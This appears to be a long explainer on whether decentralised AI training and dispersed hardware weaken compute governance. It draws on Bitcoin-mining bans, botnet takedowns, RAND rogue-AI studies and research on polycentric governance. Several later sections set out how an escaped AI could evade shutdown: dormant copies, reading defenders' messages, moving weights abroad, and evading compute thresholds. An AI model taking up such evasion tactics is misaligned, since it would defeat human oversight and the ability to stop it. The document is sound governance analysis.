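In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind published a method called DiLoCo, short for distributed low-communication training, that needs far fewer exchanges. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the text.
2. Each site trains alone for a fixed number of steps, up to 500 in the original experiments.
3. Each site calculates how far its weights have moved from the common starting point.
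4. The sites average these movements, use the average to update the shared weights, and start the next round.

If θ is the shared weights and θₘ is the weights at site m after a round, the average change across M sites is (1/M) × Σ(θₘ − θ). The update also includes some momentum from earlier rounds, which gives a much better model than plain averaging, as Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) note in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*.

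Exchanging data only once every 500 steps cuts the 5,000 years in Epoch AI's example to ten. If the sites also round each number from 32 bits to 4, the time falls to about 15 months. Later versions of the method send the weights in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend little time waiting.

Training a model across separate sites lowers its quality somewhat, because the copies at each site diverge when they train alone. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) compares this to two copies descending parallel valleys, where the average of their positions may be on the hill between them. Epoch AI calculates that going from one site to eight lowers quality as much as losing a third of the training compute. If that trend continued, 10,000 sites would need six times as much compute as a single cluster to produce an equally good model. Nobody has tried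 anything close to 10,000 sites, though, and larger models seem to lose less quality.

DiLoCo also requires each site to hold the whole model, which rules out home computers for training large models. Pluralis avoids this by giving each machine only a few of the model's layers. The machines then have to pass intermediate results to each other constantly, so Pluralis compresses those results about a hundredfold.

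### What people have trained over the internet

A standard estimate of the number of calculations in a training run is six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. The last column of the table uses this estimate.

| Run | Weights | Tokens | Who supplied the chips | Calculations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 (2024) | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Approved contributors | 6 × 10²² |
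| Covenant-72B (March 2026) | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Anyone with eight or more top-end chips | 4.8 × 10²³ |
| Pluralis-8B (July 2026) | 8.6 billion | 0.5 trillion | Anyone, mostly with consumer graphics cards | 2.6 × 10²² |
| Orion-100B (2026) | 100 billion | 0.001 trillion | The developer, which rented them | 7 × 10²⁰ |

INTELLECT-1 was a weak model. It scored 33% on MMLU, a broad exam with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. Covenant-72B scored 67%. Meta's Llama 2 70B, a 2023 model trained in a data centre on nearly twice as much text, scored 66%. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model was slightly behind Llama 2 70B on several other tests. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called Covenant-72B the kind of model "you would've been pleased to play with in 2023 or 2024" (Clark (2026), in *ImportAI 449*).

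Covenant's members made the messages they sent each other 146 times smaller. Each sent only the largest 64 changes in every block of 4,096, and used 14 bits for each change instead of 32. They stored the changes they left out and added them to later rounds.

Strangers could join the Covenant run, so its developers needed a defence against cheats. A program tested samples of the incoming updates to check whether they improved the model and whether each member had trained on its assigned text. It also scaled the updates so that no single member could dominate the average. This somewhat supports Long's premise that a network can train with unreliable or malicious members, but other networks have done worse. Cruz recalls in *Orion-100B* that an open run launched by the company Macrocosmos in June 2025 "fell over almost immediately" under overload and deliberate attacks.

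In principle, anyone could join the Covenant-72B training run, but a member needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which Cruz says cost about $50 an hour to rent. Clark counts about 20 members with eight chips each, or 160 chips. Twenty such servers would fit in one room, and anyone who rented them there could have trained the same model without the internet. As evidence about danger, the largest open run therefore mostly shows what 160 chips can do.

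Pluralis-8B is better evidence about ordinary people's hardware. Over 40 days, 330 machines joined a total of 669 times and left 607 times, yet the network was 63% as efficient as a cluster of H100s. In smaller tests, quality suffered only when fewer than about 85% of the machines took part in the averaging, and it recovered once the network dropped the failing machines. Toth and Oprisa (2026), in *Decentralised AI Training and Inference with BlockTrain*, propose having home machines train separate blocks of a model with even less communication between them. They have tested this only at small scale, and quality fell sharply when fewer than about 60% of updates arrived in time.

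Orion-100B has the most weights but is barely trained. Macrocosmos stopped training after two days to save money, when the model had been trained on a thousandth as much text as Covenant-72B. Training ran at about 65% of the speed of an equivalent data-centre set-up. One company rented all the chips, which were in five American data centres, so the run was distributed but not decentralised by Kryś and colleagues' definitions.

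Even the open runs depended on central services. Pluralis operated the gatekeeper that admitted new machines and the services that saved copies of the model. Covenant's members exchanged updates through storage at one company, Cloudflare. A court order to either company could probably have interrupted training, at least until the members found a replacement. Long's No-Off Problem therefore didn't apply to these runs while they were in progress. It applies more to the finished Covenant-72B, because its developers published the weights.

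The people who organise a network can also matter more than its hardware. Covenant AI, the company that built Covenant-72B, had left the network by April 2026. Those who remained planned a model with a trillion weights, according to a blog post by the cryptocurrency company BlockEden.xyz, *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026). They have since released a model with 10 billion weights, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic I*.

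### Whether volunteers are catching up

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralised training runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest frontier models, such as Grok 4. But the compute used in decentralised runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, while frontier training compute was growing about fivefold a year. If both trends continued, decentralised training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI expected the methods to work at frontier scale but doubted that volunteers could gather enough chips, and it thought decentralised training was unlikely to catch up this decade.

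The record since then supports the doubt. Another year of 20-fold growth would have produced a run of about 10²⁵ calculations by now. Covenant-72B, which was already under way when Epoch AI published its analysis, used about a twentieth of that, and the later runs in the table used less. Progress in 2026 was in letting strangers join runs and in using cheaper hardware. One large run could change this, because the amount of computation depends on how many chips a few organisers can attract.

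Epoch AI used two older networks to estimate how far such projects could grow. One of them, Folding@home, did 2.4 × 10¹⁸ calculations a second at its peak. A hundred days at that speed would total 2 × 10²⁵ calculations, about as many as it took to train GPT-4 and more than 40 times as many as Covenant-72B took. Kryś and colleagues warn against taking such a conversion literally, because simulating proteins is very different from training a model.

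For the Bitcoin comparison, Epoch AI values the network's machines and sites at about $30 billion, which would buy roughly one gigawatt of AI data centre, enough for a frontier run. People would have to invest that much again in AI chips and then share them. From the two cases, Epoch AI concludes that decentralised networks could become 30 to 3,000 times larger. The upper figure assumes that shared AI training will pay as well as Bitcoin has, which nobody has shown yet.

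Volunteers can instead start from an open model and improve it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Most of the work is generating the attempts, which scattered machines can do with slightly outdated copies of the model. Prime Intellect used more than 800 nodes this way to train INTELLECT-2 from an open model with 32 billion weights. INTELLECT-2 may have been worse than the original model, and Kryś and colleagues couldn't tell whether scattered training was the cause. Still, this approach suits a reckless developer with few chips better than training a new model does.

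### One company with many sites

Large companies have plenty of chips but use the same methods because they can't always get enough electricity in one place. They link several sites with private fibre-optic cables. Google trained Gemini 1.5 in more than one data centre. Rahman cites a plan for a 10-gigawatt run across 23 sites with 4,800 kilometres of cable between them. The sites would average more than 400 megawatts each, so satellites could find all of them.

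Google's latest version of the method, Decoupled DiLoCo, can also keep training when some chips fail. It divides the chips into groups that train independently and send their changes to a central program. The program waits for changes from a minimum number of groups (as few as one), allows a short grace period for others, and then updates the shared weights. In CAP theorem terms, Google gave up consistency, since the groups no longer have identical weights at every moment, and gained availability.

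Douillard and colleagues simulated 1.2 million chips that each failed about once a year. The chips did useful work 58% of the time with the usual method and 88% of the time when split into eight independent groups, and with the groups, training never stopped completely. The groups needed about a hundredth of the bandwidth, and test scores matched those of ordinary training for models of up to 9 billion weights. Because the failures were simulated and the real experiments used only thousands of chips, these results don't establish how a frontier model would fare. The team also mixed two generations of Google's chips in one run with little effect on quality, which would give companies a reason to keep using older hardware.

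For loss of control, one company training across several sites has little in common with volunteer training. The company's management can still stop the whole run, and so can whoever takes over the central program. Spreading the sites therefore does not protect against human capture or a takeover from inside, but it makes the run harder for outsiders to stop. A government that switched off the sites in its own country would slow the training, but groups abroad could continue from the latest shared weights.

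### Which countermeasures might work

European law requires safety evaluations of general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and a California law sets rules for developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶. Rahman, who like Barnett works at MIRI, calculates that a determined developer could exceed such thresholds on scattered hardware at extra cost. The calculation extrapolates far beyond experiments with at most 16 copies of a model and at most 16 billion weights, and it is least certain above 10²⁶ operations.

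Rahman then judges how well six countermeasures would work.

| Countermeasure | Against companies and private groups | Against states | Burden on everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip registry with location checks | High | Medium | Low |
| Rewards and protection for whistleblowers | High | Low | Very low |
| Registering clusters by memory as well as speed | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Inspections at short notice | Medium | Medium | Low |
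| Limits on internet speed | High | Low | Extreme |
| Monitoring of internet traffic | Very low | Very low | Medium |

Rahman recommends the top four. All four involve looking for chips, sites and people, and scattered training needs more of each than training on a single cluster does.

A registry records who owns each AI chip and every sale or disposal. Scattered training wastes some compute, so it takes more chips in total. If a registry covered most of the world's chips, a developer would find it hard to gather that many outside it. Future chips could confirm their location electronically, and if a large number stopped doing so at once, that would be a warning. Most existing chips can't do this, so they will leave a gap in location tracking for as long as they remain useful. The registry would also have to work despite smuggling, which has already taken many chips into China.

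Whistleblowers could expose a secret training project without any new hardware. People have to buy, install and repair the machines at every site, and any of them might talk. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting the project, a staff of ten would have an 82% chance of keeping the secret, and a staff of 200 would have less than a 2% chance. The same formula underlies the unilateralist's curse, but here it helps the regulator. Real employees may share the same loyalty or fear, which would make silence more likely. Rewards can help counter this, and America's financial regulator already pays informants 10% to 30% of the resulting penalties. The US Senate has passed a bill that would offer similar rewards for reporting illegal chip exports.

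Rahman estimates that a rule that counted memory would force an evader to use about five times as many sites to train an equally good model, and would raise the cost of a 10²⁵ FLOP run by about half. Each extra site gives informants and inspectors another chance to expose the run. Finding even one site could produce evidence about the rest, though Rahman advises inspecting suspected sites at the same time because modern methods let training continue when some sites drop out. Auditors could also look for the very large purchases that a secret frontier run would need.

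None of the six rates higher than medium against a state. Whistleblowers in particular have little protection if the state itself runs the project. These limits are a serious weakness for Barnett's proposed halt, which requires the major powers to be able to verify each other's compliance. Rahman thinks the recommended measures, together with ordinary intelligence work, would restore enough visibility. The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and no government has tried the full combination.

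Open volunteer networks, by contrast, are easy to detect. Pluralis had a public dashboard, and Covenant AI coordinated its run on a public blockchain, so anyone could see that they were training models. But a government might have struggled to find a legal reason to stop either run, because both were far below the European compute threshold, Covenant-72B by a factor of about 20 and Pluralis-8B by a factor of almost 400.

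### How better algorithms weaken monitoring

Monitoring would get less effective even if no chips moved, because a model of a given ability takes less compute each year. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 with a reported 1.8 trillion weights. Hyperdimensional's *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds* points out that eighteen months later, models with 8 billion weights matched the original GPT-4 on important tests.

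Rahman assumes a threefold improvement each year, the slow end of Barnett's range. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁵ calculations to train today would take no more than Covenant-72B did in less than three years. Volunteers could then train it without adding chips. Chips also deliver about 37% more calculations per dollar each year, so the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls about fourfold annually. A training run that costs $100 million now would cost about $6 million in two years. Volunteers would still trail the leading companies, which benefit from the same discoveries, but that lag would not remove the danger if it comes from a model being able to do a task of fixed difficulty.

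Slower research would give monitors more time. Rahman assumes that under a strict international agreement, training would become only 50% more efficient each year. At that rate, the computation needed to reach a given capability would take seven and a half years to fall from 10²⁵ calculations to Covenant's level. A government that tracks chips but doesn't restrict research would have less than half that time.

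Regulators could keep lowering the threshold, but *Hyperdimensional* argues that compute-based rules already reach more small developers each year as chips get cheaper. Raising the threshold to spare them would exempt more capable models. At the threefold rate, a regulator would have to cut a threshold of 10²⁵ to about 4 × 10²² over five years to keep supervising the same level of ability. INTELLECT-1 would have exceeded that lower limit, though it never used more than 112 H100s at once. Many universities have a few hundred AI chips, so the rule would also cover their computer science departments.

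## Attempts to shut down scattered computer networks

Registries and inspections only help if someone can switch off what they find. No one has yet had to switch off an AI on scattered hardware. The closest cases are China's 2021 ban on Bitcoin mining and police operations against botnets. Bitcoin mining machines, like AI chips, are specialised, expensive and use a lot of power. Botnets run on ordinary computers, but they do so without the owners' knowledge, as an escaped AI would.

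### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run machines that guess the answer to a numerical puzzle, and the network pays whoever guesses right. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance estimates where the machines are, using data from four mining pools (groups of miners who share their winnings). *New data reveals timeline of China's bitcoin mining exodus* (Rauchs, 2021) reports that these pools covered about 37% of the network in 2021. By the Centre's estimate, China's share of the network's computing power fell from 75.5% in September 2019 to 46% in April 2021, before China banned mining.

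China's government banned Bitcoin mining in June 2021. Rauchs (2021) reports in *Geographic shift* that the whole network's computing power fell by 38% that month. This was close to China's share, which suggests that most Chinese miners stopped. Bitcoin kept working because the network makes its puzzles easier when fewer machines are trying to solve them.

Most of the figures below are Cambridge data reported in DSHR's Blog's *The Great Mining Migration* (2021), CoinDesk's *China Can’t Seem to Stop Bitcoin Mining* (2022) and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *Bitcoin mining* (2022). The last row is an estimate from Philpot's *Global Hashrate Heatmap Update* (2026), which a mining-services company publishes.

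| Month | Whole network (EH/s) | China's reported share | China (EH/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2021 | 161 | 44% | 71 |
| June 2021 | 120 | 34% | 41 |
| August 2021 | 121 | 0% | 0 |
| September 2021 | 137 | 22% | 30 |
| January 2022 | 188 | 21% | 40 |
| June 2026 | 940 | 12% | 115 |

The Bitcoin network's computing power hit its low point, 57 EH/s, on 27 June 2021. It had almost recovered by 21 December and set a new record in February 2022. China's ban outlawed mining but left miners with their machines, which they shipped abroad in containers. Computing power in the United States rose from 26 EH/s in June 2021 to 71 EH/s in January 2022. Many Chinese miners were already used to moving, since they went from Xinjiang to Sichuan every rainy season for cheap hydroelectric power.

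The zero for August is almost certainly wrong. China's reported computing power rose by 30 EH/s in September, but the whole network's rose by only 16, so the total reported from everywhere else fell by about 14. Much of that computing power had probably been in China all along. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance thinks many miners stayed in China and hid behind foreign relay servers, then grew confident enough to use Chinese ones. In August, Ireland and Germany together accounted for 9% of the network's reported computing power, although the centre knows of no significant mining in either country.

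By January 2022, banned Bitcoin mining in China was more than half as large as the legal industry had been in May 2021. By June 2026, it was making more guesses per second than the legal industry had at any point in the table, though newer machines make more guesses with the same electricity. If the machines use 20 joules per trillion guesses, China's miners draw about 2.3 gigawatts, more than twice the capacity of the New Carlisle data center.

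Some officials have very likely noticed mining that uses 2.3 gigawatts. Reuters' *Bitcoin mining in China rebounds, defying 2021 ban* describes miners in Xinjiang using electricity that the region can't send elsewhere, and local governments that had built more data centres than they could fill. Making and selling mining machines also stayed legal. Canaan, a large manufacturer, earned 2.8% of its revenue in China in 2022 and 30.3% in 2024. The ban therefore seems to have failed partly because local officials had reasons to tolerate mining, and partly because it didn't cover suppliers. Controls on AI chips could start with the suppliers, since there are few of them.

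China's crackdown on Bitcoin mining is most relevant to AI compute dispersed across jurisdictions. China had nearly half of the network's hardware on its territory, and the crackdown set the network back by about six months. But China was not trying to end Bitcoin worldwide, and other countries welcomed the miners. They might be less welcoming to the owners of a dangerous AI, unless they thought the danger was exaggerated and wanted the industry. An AI could also move faster than the miners did, because it can send its weights to chips already abroad.

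### Power cuts, prices and exemptions

Damage to the electricity supply has done more lasting harm to Iran's miners than the ban did to China's. After American and Israeli strikes hit Iran's energy infrastructure in February 2026, its computing power fell from about 9 EH/s to 2 EH/s and remained there months later, according to Philpot. Iran is a small case and bombing is an extreme measure, but a planned blackout would also cut off miners' electricity, which they couldn't get around by using a relay server.

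A fall in price can also shrink a network. Bitcoin lost about half its value between October 2025 and mid-2026, and its network shrank by 12% from its December peak without any new worldwide ban. The machines that cost most to run shut down first. If members of a decentralised AI network take part to make money, a government might do more by cutting off the network's customers than by searching for its chips. This wouldn't work on members who want the model to survive for other reasons, and it might not work on an AI that needs only enough income to pay for a few chips.

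In Venezuela, the computing power used for cryptocurrency mining rose by about a fifth in a single quarter of 2026, while the government reaffirmed a total ban on mining. The state probably does most of the mining itself and enforces the ban against everyone else. A government that ordered a halt to AI could likewise exempt itself and use the safety measure to gain power over its rivals.

### Botnets with and without a centre

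Police can disable a traditional botnet by seizing its central servers, so criminals developed peer-to-peer botnets, in which each infected machine keeps a list of some of the others and gets its orders through them. In *SoK*, Rossow, Andriesse and colleagues (2013) studied the eleven such botnets active in late 2012. Some contained more than a million machines, and one family, Sality, had lasted five years. Several still used central servers for jobs such as collecting stolen data, but seizing these usually achieved little because the peer-to-peer network could direct the machines to new servers.

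Peer-to-peer botnets are also vulnerable, because each machine has to cooperate with others whose identities it can't check without a central authority. Defenders can pose as infected machines and spread false contact lists until the real ones connect only to a server the defenders control, a method security researchers call sinkholing. Fake members also threaten open networks like the one Long proposes, but in a botnet they help defenders shut the network down.

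Andriesse, Rossow and Bos emphasise in *Reliable Recon in Adversarial Peer-to-Peer Botnets* that defenders have to find a botnet's members before they can sinkhole it. The obvious method is to ask each machine for its contacts, then ask those for theirs, and so on. Rossow and colleagues found that this can underestimate a botnet's size by a factor of 100, mainly because it misses machines that accept no incoming connections. They got better counts by planting their own machines in the botnets and waiting for others to contact them.

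Some botnets have defenses against being shut down. Zeus automatically blocks machines that contact it too aggressively, which catches careless defenders, and Sality keeps track of which contacts have behaved well. Nugache, an early botnet, accepted only commands signed with its owners' secret key, so defenders who got inside still couldn't make it stop. Other botnets recovered from successful attacks by switching to a backup channel. But ZeroAccess was among the longest-lived even though it would have been fairly easy to sinkhole, so a botnet can last because nobody has seriously tried to shut it down, not because its design is strong.

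Researchers sinkholed the Kelihos botnet in September 2011 and its second version in March 2012, but a third version was running by the end of 2012. Kelihos probably succeeded a botnet called Waledac, which probably succeeded one called Storm. Each takedown worked on the targeted machines but left the criminals free to infect more.

### The operation against GameOver Zeus

In 2014, police moved against a centrally controlled botnet and a decentralized one at the same time. CryptoLocker, which locked people's files and demanded a ransom, had infected about 234,000 computers and relied on central command servers, which the police seized. GameOver Zeus, which stole banking passwords, was harder to shut down. Any infected machine could pass orders to the rest, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The botnet had infected between 500,000 and a million computers, about a quarter of them in the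 United States, according to another law firm, Hunton.

The defenders corrupted the machines' contact lists. They also had to block the malware's backup, a changing list of web addresses that it tried when it could not reach other infected machines. An American court authorised them to redirect that traffic. Police from the United States and at least nine other countries took part, according to Computerworld. CDRinfo's *FBI Cleanups GameOver Zeus, Cryptolocker Botnets* names 13 organisations that helped, including Microsoft, the network operator Level 3, and Neustar and Afilias, which managed parts of the internet's address system. The takeover happened on Friday 30 May, and the American government announced it the following Monday.

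The operation took the botnet away from its operators, but the malware stayed on victims' computers until someone removed it. The Shadowserver Foundation, a non-profit security group that took part, collected data on infected machines so that their owners could be told. SecurityWeek reported that an update earlier that year had made the malware protect itself, so removing it wasn't easy. Evgeniy Bogachev, whom the United States charged with running the botnet, stayed out of reach in Russia, and within about six weeks criminals were spreading a new version of the malware.

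All the machines ran the same malware, and a weakness in it let defenders reach them all at once, so the police did not have to persuade up to a million owners to switch their machines off. A shared flaw in an escaped AI's software might be just as useful to defenders.

Sinkholing works because a bot does very little without commands. But a full AI replicator would carry its own model, so an isolated copy could keep working and spreading. Defenders would then have to clean every machine, which they never managed with GameOver Zeus.

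### Why some networks break when they lose their hubs

*Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) explains why some scattered networks are much easier to break than others. The researchers simulated networks in which every member has a similar number of links, and networks in which most members have few links and some hubs have very many. They then removed members, either at random or starting with the best connected, and measured how many steps it took to get from one remaining member to another.

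When the network had hubs, losing a random 5% of its members made almost no difference, because nearly all of them were unimportant. Losing the best-connected 5% doubled the average distance between members, and losing more of the best-connected members broke the network into fragments. When the network had no hubs, it made little difference which members were lost first.

A simplified example shows why. Suppose a botnet has a million machines, linked at random, with four links each. A machine you reach by following one link has three others. The network holds together as long as, on average, more than one of those three leads to a working machine. The police therefore have to remove about two-thirds of the machines to break up the network, and targeting the best-connected machines doesn't help, because all have four links.

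Now suppose that 99% of the machines have two links each and the other 1% have 202 each. The average is still four, but about half of all links now lead to one of these hubs. A machine reached by following a link has about 102 other links on average, so random failures would have to remove about 99% of the machines to break up the network. But if the police remove only the 10,000 hubs, the remaining machines lose about half their links. A machine reached by following a surviving link then has only about half a working link beyond it on average, so the network falls apart.

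CryptoLocker's command servers were hubs, so seizing them was enough to shut the network down. Peer-to-peer botnets keep each machine's contact list short, which makes large hubs less likely. Sinkholing gets around this by making the infected machines depend on a new hub, a server the defenders control. Real botnets may still be harder to shut down than simple models predict. *Revisiting Botnet Models and Their Implications for Takedown Strategies* (Yen and Reiter) points out that earlier studies ignored whether well-connected machines tend to link to each other. If they do, police can remove several of them and the others can still keep the core of the network connected.

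China's ban on Bitcoin mining was closer to a random failure than to a targeted attack, because it affected machines based on where they were, not because other machines depended on them. The mining pools, Bitcoin's closest equivalent to hubs, kept running.

Breaking up a network of AI systems matters only if the systems depend on each other, and complete copies of a finished model don't. Their hubs are the outside providers they all depend on, such as a site that hosts the weights or a company that rents out chips. If thousands of copies rent from one cloud company, that company can stop them all, even if the copies are poorly connected to each other.

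### Three last resorts against a rogue AI

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers an emergency in which a rogue AI has spread around the world and threatens humanity or the survival of the American government. Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, assessed three options that the United States might carry out alone and at short notice, but none looked reliable.

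One way to shut down scattered computers is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. A strong pulse covers only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail. A windowless building with metal walls weakens the pulse tenfold, and large data centres are often built similarly. The pulse might do more harm to power grids than to computers, and people need the grids as much as the AI does. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war.

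The second is to shut down the internet. Vermeer describes three ways to try it:

| Target | Why it might work | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| The system by which networks tell each other where to send data | If the largest network companies all withdrew their routes, most of the internet would become unreachable | Most of these companies are probably outside the United States, and an AI might set up other routes |
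| The system that turns website names into numerical addresses | It depends on 13 root servers with 12 operators, nine of them American and the others in allied countries | Stored copies would keep most names working for about a day, and an AI could use the numbers directly |
| Exchange points and undersea cables | Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and some key cables would disrupt most traffic | There are over 1,000 exchange points, as well as private cables and satellites |

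The internet has hubs, and attacking them would disrupt it. In 2016, an estimated 50% to 70% of all traffic passed through data centres in one county in Virginia. But even a successful shutdown of the internet would only stop the AI from spreading. Existing copies would keep running, and people would have to find them and shut them down without the internet. Hospitals, banks and power companies would also struggle without it.

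The third option is to use other AI programs against the rogue AI. One version, which Vermeer calls digital vermin, would copy itself onto machines and use up their computing power to leave the rogue AI with less. Another would look for copies of the rogue AI and delete them. Vermeer thinks this approach relatively more likely to work, partly because the defenders could use whole data centres while the rogue AI would have to use whatever machines it could find. But neither version exists, and a program capable of beating a rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

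These findings are about the worst case. Vermeer assumes the AI can survive without people to maintain its hardware, and deliberately leaves out narrower measures such as cutting the power to particular data centres. Vermeer expects such measures to work better than a pulse where the targets are known. The study therefore gives little reason to doubt that a government could stop an AI confined to a few large sites. If anything, it makes stopping the AI at that stage more attractive, since the alternatives get so much worse once it has spread. Vermeer also recommends that countries agree in advance on what to do, so that each could act at home.

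### Four rehearsals of a rogue AI attack

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-hour exercise in which RAND asked 50 people in four groups to act as the American president's senior security advisers during a simulated cyberattack. Seven were current or former senior government officials, ten were current or former government staff, and the rest were analysts. In the first half of the exercise, which was held in 2025, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was behind it. In the second half, set a week later, the players learned that AI agents had carried out the attack on their own, had spread worldwide and were taking over factories.

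Uncertainty about the attacker stalled much of the planning. If China had launched the attack, the players wanted to prepare for a war over Taiwan. If a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help to lock down networks before it spread further. They saw no way of doing both, but they could agree on measures that made sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be infected.

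All four groups wanted to shut down infected systems but doubted that the government could. They didn't know which systems were most at risk or how to reach the companies responsible, many of which might be foreign. Some suggested building physical off switches into robots and similar machines, since an AI that had taken over a machine's software could ignore an order sent to that software. Others worried that a government might misuse so many switches.

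The exercise can't show that a real shutdown would fail. RAND wrote the scenario, in which the agents had already spread everywhere by the second half, so some of the players' pessimism came from the scenario itself. The exercise is better evidence that the United States has no plan. The players said the country had not worked out how to find compromised systems and shut them down, or built the means to do so.

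### How an AI would differ from miners and bots

Defenders' biggest advantage is that AI chips are scarce. Suppose a self-copying AI is running on a botnet of a million household devices, and the police clean all but 10,000 of them. If the number of infected devices doubles every three days, as in the earlier example, the AI is back to a million in about 20 days. Now suppose an AI is running on 100,000 H100s and loses all but 1,000. That is still enough for many copies of itself, but to recover it has to break into other data centres or find tens of thousands of dollars for every chip it buys. Defenders also have far fewer places to search for AI chips than for home computers.

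AI chips use a lot of electricity, which can also help governments find them, but China's experience with cryptocurrency miners shows that local officials may not act on the information. A ban on AI could leave equipment intact for somebody to restart, as has happened with bans before. Listed mining companies have announced more than $70 billion in contracts for AI and similar computing, which shows that one industry can use the other's sites and power lines.

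An AI's biggest advantage is that it could respond to a takedown while it was happening. The owners of Kelihos responded to each of its two takedowns with a new version, but only after they had lost the old one. A capable AI might notice the false contacts, change its software the same day and leave some copies dormant until the search was over. It might also learn of the takedown in advance. The GameOver Zeus operation involved people in at least ten countries, and an AI that could read some of their messages would have known about it before that Friday. The players in RAND's exercise asked for secure communications for much the same reason.

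But how quickly an AI can respond depends on its hardware. On hardware like Zhou and Freeman's TV boxes, an AI could take days to solve a hard problem, and a takedown like the one in 2014 could be over by then. An AI that hid on household devices would have to rely mostly on defences written in advance, as the people who wrote Zeus did. To outthink the people running a takedown while it was under way, it would probably need AI chips, which are the hardware a government has the best chance of finding and switching off.

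## Field studies of governance by many independent authorities

A government that can find every large cluster of AI chips may still switch them off too late, or switch off only its rivals' chips. Some political scientists think that many independent authorities often govern better than one, and researchers have tested this idea in studies of police forces, irrigation canals, forests, fisheries and climate policy.

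### What makes a system polycentric

In 1961, Vincent Ostrom, Charles Tiebout and Robert Warren described American metropolitan areas, where many separate towns and agencies provided public services side by side, as polycentric. They meant that these areas had many centres of decision-making that were formally independent of each other. Critics called this arrangement chaotic, but the three scholars thought the centres could work as one system if they took account of each other, for example by competing, signing contracts or taking disputes to a shared court. Researchers would have to check, rather than assume, that the centres did this in a particular city.

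Vincent's wife, Elinor Ostrom, a 2009 Nobel laureate in economics, extended the idea to natural resources and the climate. *Polycentric Climate Governance* (Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema, 2024) quotes her definition, in which authorities work at different scales and each has considerable independence to make rules within its own domain. Later researchers emphasise that the authorities exercise this independence under some overarching rules, which somebody has to enforce.

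Dispersed hardware alone does not meet this definition. Google's many data centres have one management, so they count as a single centre. A thousand owners with a hundred chips each would be a thousand centres, but they would form a system only if they had common rules and a way to detect and punish violations. Ten companies with such rules could be polycentric even if all their chips were in one building. The institutions of one country could also be polycentric because, as Kellner and colleagues point out, a state has courts, provinces and agencies that can act separately.

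### Small police forces and large ones

In the early 1970s, three small towns next to Indianapolis had their own police forces. Many people thought these forces were too small to be effective and expected the city's force to absorb them. *Using Citizen Surveys to Evaluate the Organization of Policing* (Whitaker, Ostrom and Parks, 1977) describes a test of whether the small forces were less effective. Each town had 12,000 to 16,000 people and 18 to 25 officers, while the city force had more than 1,100. The researchers paired each town with an adjoining city neighbourhood that had similar residents and housing, and surveyed people in both.

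The city force did no better than the town forces on any measure of service. People it served were victims of crime more often, got help less often and waited longer for it. The city force cost about $10.72 per resident, compared with $12.76 in the towns. Small forces also did better in studies in Grand Rapids and Nashville. In Chicago, the city spent about 14 times as much per person on policing as two poor villages nearby, but residents of similar city neighbourhoods reported no better experiences.

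A larger study in St. Louis compared 44 neighbourhoods and got more mixed results. The table gives the share of neighbourhoods in each group that did better than average.

| Measure | 10 officers or fewer | 11 to 76 officers | 436 or 2,200 officers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer victims of crime | 78% | 42% | 45% |
| More people received help | 33% | 67% | 36% |
| More people said police respond very rapidly | 33% | 79% | 9% |
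| More people rated the police outstanding | 44% | 67% | 9% |
| Fewer people knew someone the police had mistreated | 44% | 46% | 63% |

Mid-sized forces did best on three of these five measures, and the largest did best on one. *Policing the Beat*, Mastrofski's later study of 42 neighbourhoods, found only "some support" for the idea that small forces police differently. Matching on income and housing may miss other differences between people who live in a separate town and their neighbours across the boundary. Small forces also spent more of their budgets on patrols, which residents see, while Indianapolis spent more on detectives, whose work may benefit people elsewhere.

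A study of policing in 80 metropolitan areas found that the best number of providers depended on the service. Policing was more efficient where many forces ran their own patrols, and where only a few organisations provided support such as radio communication and crime laboratories.

### Why farmers got water to the end of the canal

On an irrigation canal, farmers near the source can take all the water before it reaches those at the far end. Elinor Ostrom's *How Farmer Managed Irrigation Systems Build Social Capital* compares 183 farmer-run canal systems in Nepal with 48 run by a government agency. Enough water reliably reached the far end in 53% of the farmer-run systems and 11% of the agency-run ones, although most of the agency's systems had steel gates and cement-lined canals.

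Ostrom's explanation is that farmers near the source needed help from those at the far end. Many of their dams were made of mud and wood and had to be rebuilt often. Farmers near the source couldn't do this alone, so they had to leave the far-end farmers enough water to make helping worthwhile. A permanent dam removed the need for help, so the far-end farmers lost their bargaining power. Cement lining, by contrast, helped the far-end farmers because less water leaked away.

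If this is right, the number of decision-makers matters less than whether they depend on each other. A company that can train a frontier model on its own chips can ignore the other decision-makers, however many there are, just as a farmer beside a permanent dam can ignore the neighbours.

The researchers began with 135 written case studies, then visited 80 systems to fill gaps and add cases, so the sample was not random. They deliberately added large farmers' systems and small agency ones, and the difference remained after they allowed for size and slope. The comparison could still favor farmers' systems, because a canal that farmers abandoned long ago is less likely to appear in a case study, and an agency may build where farmers have found the job too hard. Ostrom acknowledges that some farmers' systems "failed totally".

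### Which rules go with success

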